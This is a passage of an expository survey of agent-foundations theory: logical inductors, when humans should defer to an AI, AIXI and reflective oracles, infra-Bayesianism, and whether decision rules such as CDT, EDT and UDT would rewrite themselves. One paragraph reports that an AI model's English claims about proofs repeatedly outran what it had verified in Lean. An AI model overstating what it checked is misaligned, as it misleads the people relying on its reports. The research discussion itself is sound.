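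A logical inductor also avoids overconfidence. It learns to expect that no contradiction in Peano arithmetic will turn up within any length of search that a program can compute in advance, but it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself can't prove. Similarly, the agent learns not to expect Fenner's program, which searches for ever for a proof that it never halts, to halt within any time that can be computed in advance, but it doesn't rule out that the program might halt.

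### What the long run leaves open

All of these guarantees hold in the long run, and in general no program can compute how long that is. Suppose we could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is further below $1 than a theorem's price could be by then. If the sentence has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second search would succeed. One of the searches would always finish, so we would have a general test for provability, which Turing showed to be impossible.

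A logical inductor's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary. We could replace its first million days of prices with any numbers and it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a finite number of days. An agent could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents on every day that anyone ever runs it and still satisfy the criterion.

The construction is also far too slow for practical use, because it searches for prices by brute force. It doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, though any practical reasoner must. *ARCHES* adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs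 is "not very transparent".

"Logical Induction" describes its theory as a counterpart to ideal methods of prediction that no computer can run, not as a practical tool. The theory does well by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. The paper lists 17 conditions that a good reasoner about unproved mathematics might be expected to meet. Its algorithm was designed to satisfy only two of them, that a program can compute its beliefs and that it is hard to exploit, and ten more followed from these. The algorithm cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition about general claims. The theory is a weaker match for the original question, which was usually about what to believe now about one calculation, with the time available.

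### Learning which choices keep their promises

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but makes no decisions. Decisions add a difficulty, because an agent usually sees the reward only for the option it takes. An agent that wrongly expects an option to go badly may never try it, and so never correct the mistake.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) requires the agent to experiment. The agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended option and a promised reward. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and it then follows those whose recommendations yield the high rewards promised.

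For example, suppose that each day the agent can choose 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is even, or a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the first ticket and promises 50 cents. Another recommends the second ticket and promises 90 cents. If the digits behave as if they were random, tests of the first hypothesis bring in about what it promised, so the agent should come to do at least that well on average without computing any digit in advance. Tests of the second bring in only about 10 cents each. The agent has to keep testing it, but can do so increasingly rarely, so that the cost per decision becomes negligible.

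This agent can also face environments that contain a description of it, where assuming that it knows every logical fact leads to contradictions. Games are the main example, because each player tries to predict the others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a "folk theorem" about the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play each other. In the ordinary theory of repeated games, folk theorems show that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, from steady cooperation to mutual punishment. A theorem of this kind describes what is possible between two agents but doesn't establish whether they will cooperate.

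The requirement to test everything suits an agent that can recover from its mistakes. The reservoir program can't keep testing the hypothesis that it should open all the gates in a storm, and an agent that tests a rewrite of its own goals may not exist afterward to record the result. This is a serious gap for self-modification, since the most important changes are often the hardest to undo.

### When should one inductor trust another?

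Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about trust compares one process with itself at a later time. As of 2026, Demski has been working on a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. He asks when the first should come to trust the second. In his earlier work on tiling, he defined one agent as trusting another if it would prefer not to modify the other agent when given the chance to do so in certain ways.

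The link between believing someone and letting them decide is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that opening a reservoir gate gains 1 if it is safe and loses 9 if it isn't, so it is worth doing only if the probability of safety is above 90%. An engineer puts the probability at 80%. An AI will study the question for longer, and she expects it to arrive at 98% with probability 0.75 and at 26% with probability 0.25. (These average 80%, as they should if she trusts it.) If she would adopt whichever figure it reached, her options are:

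Keep the gate shut: 0
Open it now: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1
Let the AI decide: 0.75 × (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9) = 0.6

She should leave the decision to the AI, even though she can't predict what it will choose. All of this depends on whether she is willing to adopt the AI's probabilities as her own. In the long run, a logical inductor adopts its own later probabilities in this way, but it would need evidence before it trusted a different reasoner. It could learn to trust a source as Hardy might trust Ramanujan, but the theorem that shows this requires an efficient program to generate the source's claims, and a more capable AI may produce claims that no program available to the human side could generate. People are also unsure what feedback they should give on some questions, such as moral ones.

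The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes an attempt to fill this gap through a project on trust between logical inductors. The project translates a criterion from work on when to defer to an expert into the setting of logical induction, and examines which concrete proposals for AI would meet it. The author has concentrated on positive results and a collaborator, Anson Berns, on negative ones. They did most of the mathematics by talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and had it check the proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Several times, they found a large gap between the model's claims in English and what it had verified. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe people and AI systems well, and the post concludes that human judgement is still the bottleneck.

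The post acknowledges that its model addresses how to specify a good target for an AI but not whether training would produce a system that pursues it, that its simple decision rule ignores updateless choice, and that it leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if an AI announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. The forecast would then be accurate and would improve the AI's record, although a different forecast might have been just as accurate without making the bank fail.

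## How can an agent model a world that contains the agent?

An AI whose forecast can make a bank fail is part of the world it is forecasting. AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, instead acts on its environment from outside, like Alexei, and assumes that nothing in that environment can overwrite how it chooses.

### AIXI's formula

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which includes a reward rₜ. To predict percepts, it averages over every environment that a program can generate:

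ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Each ν is a hypothesis about the environment, and ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the probability it gives to those percepts if the agent takes those actions. The weight w(ν) is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that takes one more bit to write down therefore starts with half the weight. The average, ξ, is AIXI's belief about what its actions will lead to. It then picks the action aₜ that maximises:

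Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the last step, m, and ξ weights that total by its probability. Each Σ sums over the percepts that might arrive at a step. Each max means that AIXI will take the best action at that step, given what it has seen by then.

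Suppose there are only two possible environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, and two steps remaining. In the simpler one, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the simpler environment a probability of 80%.

Pull left first: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8
Pull right first: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

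The agent gets a reward of 1 even when its first guess is wrong, because it learns from an unrewarded pull which lever to use next. AIXI needs no separate instruction to learn, since the nested maxima already include the value of information.

### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses include every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. Its average over them, ξ, also has this property, but its choices don't. To choose, AIXI must compare the values of two actions, and when estimates can only rise, the action with the lower estimate may still turn out to have the higher value. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that with an infinite horizon, no program can find AIXI's choices, even as the limit of an endless series of guesses. A program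 can do this for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, but even that version is harder to compute than its hypotheses.

So no hypothesis that AIXI considers describes a world containing an AIXI. If two AIXI agents interact, each assigns zero probability to the environment it is actually in, and the theorems that guarantee good long-run predictions don't apply.

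Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and always play a best reply to those beliefs. If each player's beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

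Small classes of strategies that contain their own best replies are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Take the strategies that cooperate until a fixed day or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting on day 10 may do best to start on day 9, which is another strategy in the class. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may lie outside the class. We could add that reply, but the other player's beliefs would then have to cover it, and that player's best reply could change to another strategy outside the class, and so on.

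### A question that a program may ask about itself

The game Matching Pennies shows why more computing power alone doesn't help. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins otherwise. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code and predict each other correctly. If the first shows heads, the second predicts this and shows tails, but then the first would have predicted tails and shown tails too. If each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever ends. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help either, because it can't determine this for programs that use the oracle.

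Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined a device that can. We give it a program M and a fraction p, and it answers the question "Is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" M may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle says yes.
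- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle says no.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Let D be a program that queries the oracle about whether D will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2. D returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the answer is yes, so D returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

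If q < 1/2, D returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always say yes, which makes q = 1, a contradiction. If q > 1/2, D returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always say no, which makes q = 0, also a contradiction. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because D then returns 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. If D asked about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 20% of the time. The paradox goes away because nobody can find out exactly which side of the threshold the answer lies on. The same is true of the logical inductor's price for a sentence about that price.

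An oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that this is possible. Take an infinite list that gives a tentative probability that each program returns 1 and a tentative chance that the oracle answers yes to each question. To revise a question's chance, we set it to 1 if the program's listed probability is above p and to 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the chance may take any value from 0 to 1. To revise a program's probability, we run the program for one step and look up the listed probability for the program that remains. If the step was a coin toss or a question to the oracle, we average over the possible results, using the listed chances for the oracle's answers.

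A list that this revision can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, provided that the permitted revisions of any list form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. Random answers are needed to meet this condition. If the oracle had to answer a definite yes or no when the probability was exactly p, the only permitted chances of a yes would be 0 and 1, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

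### Agents as ordinary parts of the world

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. With utilities between 0 and 1, it writes a program E that returns 1 with probability:

(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

The agent then asks the oracle whether the probability that E returns 1 is greater than 1/2. If action 1 is worth 0.7 and action 0 is worth 0.4, E returns 1 with probability 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent does equally well either way. E can also describe a world containing other agents that choose in the same way and are ordinary parts of that world, as rocks are.

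Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium when they meet in a one-off game. In Matching Pennies, each shows heads half the time. Ordinary game theory allows players to randomise, but here the randomness comes from the oracle's answers about programs that try to outguess each other.

They also proved that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. If two drivers have to pick a side of the road, one oracle sends both to the left and another sends both to the right. The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, a question many would expect a theory of rational players to answer. The drivers avoid a crash because they consult the same oracle, and the theory doesn't explain how they came to share it.

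### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one. Leike and colleagues found an algorithm that approaches one by trial and error. At stage k, it gives tentative answers to the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether any answer breaks the conditions. If every way of extending the current answers fails, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles. We can stop the algorithm at any time and read its current answers, but we can't tell how close they are to the final ones.

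Reflective oracles therefore can't reveal in general whether programs halt. If one could, a program could use it to calculate that same oracle's answer to a question about the program's own output, and then do the opposite. The program's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer correctly and without randomness, but the program would make any such answer wrong.

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Some of these programs never finish, so the oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1 consistently. A weighted average over the class is itself in the class, as with AIXI. But the best policy for any environment in the class can now also run on a machine with the oracle, because comparing two actions takes only one query to the oracle. A version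 of AIXI built on this class can therefore consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

### Accurate beliefs and bad play

Even with a grain of truth, an agent that doesn't know which game it is playing may never learn to play well. Leike and colleagues give an example from Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but each player began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would lead to a reward of 0 forever. Neither tests this belief, and everything they observe fits their predictions.

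The remedy is Thompson sampling. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If all the agents do this in any computable game, then for any margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of the best reply approaches 1. But the theorem does not account for permanent damage done along the way, because it compares the agent with the best it could do from its present position. A reservoir program that destroyed the dam while trying out a hypothesis would count as acting optimally from then on.

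*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the oracle from two symbols to any finite number and keeps it computable in the limit. It also proves a result that the earlier paper only suggested. In a known game that repeats forever, players who have a broad prior over this class and maximise expected reward eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. They don't need Thompson sampling or the knowledge that the others reason as they do. This is surprising for Matching Pennies, because players have to randomise in equilibrium and maximising expected reward never requires that. The oracle again supplies the randomness. Wyeth and colleagues say that equilibria arise naturally here "at least insofar as it is natural" to give the players a common oracle.

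### Testing a familiar complaint

AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as given. A more direct way to put it inside its world is to treat actions and percepts as a single sequence and let the same hypotheses explain both. Researchers generally assumed that this would fail because the agent's actions would still be too hard for any of its hypotheses to compute. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) names this agent "joint AIXI" and tries to prove that assumption.

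In one environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same bit back. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns that the bit is copied. Again and again, the probability it gives to the copied bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount. If that probability were 0.9 on fifty occasions, the probability it gave to the whole sequence of correct percepts would be at most about 0.5%, and over time this falls to zero. AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is that the percept copies the action, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence never falls below that hypothesis's starting weight. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the actions, so a sequence of strange actions can keep favouring hypotheses that are wrong about the percepts.

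But Wyeth and Hutter also found that normalising joint AIXI's probabilities fixes this. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop or get stuck, so its probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. For example, if joint AIXI gives 0.6 to the copied bit and 0.1 to the other one, normalisation raises the first to about 0.86. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are.

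Together, the two results show more precisely than the original complaint where the agent goes wrong. If normalising is enough to bring the prediction to 1, the unnormalised agent can't have kept expecting the wrong bit, and must have given the missing probability to the possibility that no bit would come. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether normalising also works when the environment is random, and doubt that it does. Their negative result also has a large gap, since it lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce a sequence that defeats it, so the usual argument for its failure is still unproved in the case that matters most.

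### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues also use one model for actions and percepts, but choose the hypotheses so that the agent is among them. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after each percept and each action.

To give these agents a grain of truth, they adapted reflective oracles and also built an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a weighted average over all universes whose programs can ask about the average itself. Their question has the form "After this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" As before, the oracle may answer at random when the two are equal, and Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent version exists. It has both advantages and drawbacks:

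| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a question is about | Any program that can use the oracle | The average over all such programs |
| Probability lost to programs that never finish | Shared out arbitrarily between 0 and 1 | Left out |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Questions per action | No limit | Limit set in advance |
| Planning | Infinite horizon | Finite, but can lengthen over time |

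If the agent gives the true universe a positive weight, its predictions converge to the truth about both the world and its own behaviour. Unlike in ordinary learning, that truth depends on the agent's prior, because the true universe includes the agent and a different prior would make the agent act differently.

An agent that can predict itself might not need to plan far ahead. It could choose the best next action and assume that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always plans one step ahead, choosing the best next action amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI. They gave a condition under which it would end up planning as well as AIXI, and conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture.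 For some choices of the language in which we measure program length, there is a computable environment in which an agent with a fixed planning depth never reaches the best policy, even though it has a grain of truth. As in the Matching Pennies example, a strong prior can keep the agent from trying something better. The problem disappears if the agent plans further and further ahead over time.

Since the agent learns from its own actions, they can also tell it about other agents. Suppose it plays a single prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent gives 80% to universes in which its opponent is an exact copy of it, and 20% to universes in which the opponent tosses a coin. If both kinds of universe made its own two actions equally likely, then:

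Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.8
Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2

The agent cooperates, although defection yields a higher reward against any fixed move by the opponent. Meulemans and colleagues call the stable outcomes among such agents "embedded equilibria", which can include cooperation that no Nash equilibrium allows. Their result depends on treating one's own choice as evidence about others, a step many decision theorists reject.

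They also proved that a prior based on program length always links the agent's behaviour to its environment to some degree. A universe with two different agents, each of which takes 1,000 bits to describe, may need about 2,000 bits. If the agents are copies, it needs little more than 1,000, so the prior gives it far more weight. Preferring simple hypotheses therefore favours universes in which agents are similar, but the theorem doesn't imply that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile in any particular game.

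All these agents have unlimited computing power, so a faster version of their own code would not help them. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of AIXI with a reflective oracle but say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Orseau and Ring proposed a model at the other extreme, in which the agent is just a string of bits in the memory of the program that runs the world, so anything in the world could rewrite it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence.

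### When no hypothesis is exactly true

Reflective oracles enlarge the set of hypotheses until the truth is in it. Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed with Alexander Appel since 2020, starts from the idea that an agent smaller than its world will never have an exactly true hypothesis. A hypothesis can instead be incomplete. In the simplest version, it is a convex set H of probability distributions, and it is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. The agent values a policy π by its worst case:

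V(π) = the minimum, over all P in H, of the expected utility of π under P

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest V. Suppose the reservoir program believes only that the chance of heavy rain is between 20% and 70%. Keeping the gates shut is worth 0 if it rains heavily and 10 otherwise, while opening them a little is worth 5 either way. In the worst case, a 70% chance of heavy rain, keeping them shut has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the program opens them a little. An ordinary Bayesian who put the chance of heavy rain at 45% would value keeping them shut at 5.5 and would therefore keep them shut.

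The full definition is more complicated because the agent has to learn without abandoning its original plan. The definition replaces each distribution with a pair consisting of a measure (whose total may be less than 1) and a constant. After each observation, the constant records the utility the agent would have received if it had observed something else. Without that record, the worst case after an observation could differ from the worst case the agent planned for, and the agent would then want to change its policy.

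An incomplete hypothesis can describe the copying environment that causes difficulty for Joint AIXI. The set of all distributions in which each percept copies the action before it contains the truth however the agent chooses its actions, so nobody has to find a program that computes those choices. Kosoy and Appel have also proved bounds on regret, which here means how much an agent loses while it learns, compared with what it could have guaranteed itself had it known the right set from the start. These bounds hold even if an adversary picks a new distribution from the set in every round. They apply to fairly general decision problems, but they require the right set to be among the agent's hypotheses, so the approach weakens the grain-of-truth requirement without removing it. The sets also have to be narrow enough to be useful. If a hypothesis allows anything to happen after any action, every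 policy has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer one.

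## Which decision rules would choose to keep themselves?

A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it sees no gain, by the rule's own standard, in replacing it. An infra-Bayesian agent carries a constant from one observation to the next, which stops it from wanting to change its plan halfway. The two best-known decision rules have no such mechanism. An agent that follows either of them can foresee situations in which it would do better if it used a different rule, so it would rewrite itself if it could.

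Trouble usually arises when someone can predict what the agent will do. Programs are easier to predict than people, since anyone with a copy of the code can run or analyse it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

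Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that it was going to take that action:

Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action brings about. The choice can't change what is already in the box, so the agent uses the same probability p that the million is there in both lines:

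Closed box only: p × $1,000,000
Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The evidential agent takes only the closed box and usually leaves with $1 million. The causal agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, although a friend who could see into the closed box would always have advised it to take both. With these prizes, the two rules disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance, because the evidential agent takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

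### What a causal agent turns into

Suppose the causal agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and the predictor will examine its code on Tuesday. The rewrite would affect what she finds, so even by causal reasoning, becoming an agent that takes only the closed box is worth $990,000, while staying the same is worth $11,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to stop following causal decision theory.

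Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the same point with a causal agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it will turn down the same rewrite afterwards, because it then treats the copy's move as fixed, and defecting gives a better outcome against any fixed move. Its goal is the same both times, but the second time it traces the effects of its choice from a point after the copying.

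Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent would not rewrite itself into something satisfactory, so its designers cannot rely on it to fix its own decision rule. On Monday, the agent prefers to become one that will always do whatever looks best by Monday's causal reasoning. If a predictor scans the new agent on Tuesday, the new agent takes only the closed box. But if she scanned the old agent on Sunday, nothing the agent did on Monday could have affected the boxes, so the new agent takes both. It will do the same for every prediction based on the Sunday scan, however long it runs.

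Someone who holds a copy of the original code can exploit this. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher with a computer virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he obtains the code but before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it can never pay. If it were the kind of agent that accepts this rewrite, the researcher would see this in the original code and not release the virus. But the causal agent reasons that his prediction depends on his copy of the old code, which it cannot change. If the virus is going to be released anyway, the rewrite would only increase the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

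That figure depends on the agent being sure that it isn't in a simulation. If the researcher makes his prediction by running the old code in a detailed simulation, the agent may be unsure whether it is inside that simulation. If it is, its choice affects what he decides. This possibility doesn't arise if he analyses the code without running it.

Evidential agents have a similar weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a letter that explains her procedure and asks for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no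 scandal, so the agent expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. It pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, the same agent would expect these losses:

As an agent that pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
As an agent that refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

So the evidential agent would also rewrite itself, given the chance early enough.

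### Counterfactual mugging

Both rules fail in a simpler problem, which Vladimir Nesov posted in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the two dispositions are worth:

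Pay after heads: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45
Refuse after heads: $0

Once an agent has seen the coin land heads, paying costs it $10 and gains it nothing. Causal and evidential agents therefore both refuse, although beforehand both would have committed to paying.

Five months later, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a rule, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), under which the agent pays without any commitment. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output Y. It picks the output that looks best by its prior, the probabilities it had before it took X into account. In Nesov's problem, an agent following UDT knows that the coin landed heads and uses that fact to look up what to do after heads. But it still gives the tails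 case a weight of one half when it works out the right response to heads.

In most situations this makes no difference. For example, an updateless agent will choose the policy "take an umbrella if it is raining and leave it at home otherwise" for the usual reasons. It matters when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens to it after another.

### One response at a time or all at once

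Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. After observation o, it takes the action a that maximises

E[u | my policy gives a at o]

where u is utility and the expectation uses the prior. Dai found that an agent following this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport illustrate the problem in *Understanding Trust* with an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. After the first press, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice but tells it that this is the second round.

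Suppose the agent's prior probability of pressing red in the other round is 80%, and its choice in this round tells it nothing about the other. Green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. It reasons the same way in the other round and ends up with $5 when it could have had $10. Green would look at least as good as red only if the agent thought it had at least a one-in-three chance of pressing green in the other round. If the experimenter hadn't told it which round it was in, both choices would have been responses to the same observation, so the agent would have pressed green.

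Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, considers complete policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a way things might turn out, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives E supposing it implements policy f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best f before looking at its input, then does what f prescribes for that input. There are four policies for the two buttons, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so the agent presses green twice. But with two possible actions, the number of policies grows from about a million for 20 observations to more than 10³⁰ for 100.

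Choosing whole policies doesn't protect an agent from every kind of blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent that chooses among policies refuses to pay in the ordinary virus case, but still pays the researcher who obtained its original code, because it treats his prediction as independent of its present choice. An agent using Dai's rule instead supposes that its algorithm gives a certain output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. It is hard to say exactly what that supposition means, and functional decision theory is one later attempt to do so.

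### A model with sham modifications

UDT seems designed to be reflectively stable, since it already does what it would have committed itself to doing. However, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport knew of no published theorem showing that it is, and set out to prove one. They study agents that maximise expected utility, unlike those that face the Löbian obstacle, and ask when their agents would strictly prefer to modify themselves.

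In this model, an action is self-modifying if it forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Every self-modifying action has a sham version that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

Suppose the robot's policy is to rewire itself in the morning so that it must press green in the evening, and also to press red in the evening. The instruction to press red never takes effect. If we replace the rewiring with pretending to rewire, and change "red" to "green", the new policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification. When one modification forces another, we repeat the replacement until no modifications are left. Demski and his co-authors call the resulting policy the effective policy, eff(π). They assume that this process always ends and gives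 a single result, which rules out loops of modifications.

They also need to assume that the world is fair, because otherwise it could simply punish agents for staying as they are. A world that penalises the robot for walking east is fair, since the robot can walk another way, but one that penalises it for being written in C++ is not. Formally:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | my policy is π₁] = E[u | my policy is π₂]

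This assumption excludes some realistic cases. It would fail, for example, if Gandhi's captors scanned his brain to check that he had taken the pill. The model also leaves out the most ordinary reason for a program to rewrite itself, which is to do the same calculations faster.

Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no modifications, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, fairness implies that they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by one without modifications that is just as good.

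Demski and his co-authors don't find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses all of an agent's actions in a single calculation, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one, and the situation that Vinge's principle describes never arises. The theorem is close to the claim that an agent with a complete plan doesn't need a device to make it follow that plan.

### Trusting a choice one hasn't made yet

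UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses each response separately and may be unsure about its other responses. It can also have a good reason to modify itself. In the button problem, an agent that expects to press red in the second round would gain by modifying itself to press green instead. Any theorem that UDT 1.0 would choose to keep itself therefore has to exclude such cases.

The first attempt assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as what the agent would do. The agent's effective policy, which contains no modifications, is as good as its actual one, so each action in the effective policy must look at least as good as what the agent would do. This proves the result, but Demski and his co-authors call the premise "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The theorem simply assumes that the agent thinks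 well of its decisions, without deriving that trust from anything the agent knows about how it makes them.

Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force a further modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a modification is worth the same as its sham version together with the supposition that the agent would give the forced response anyway.
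- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever response belongs to the best pair of actions" as from the best pair itself. (The argmax of a set of options is the option with the highest value.)
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response that is best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose the response that is best by itself, though it may not know which one that is.

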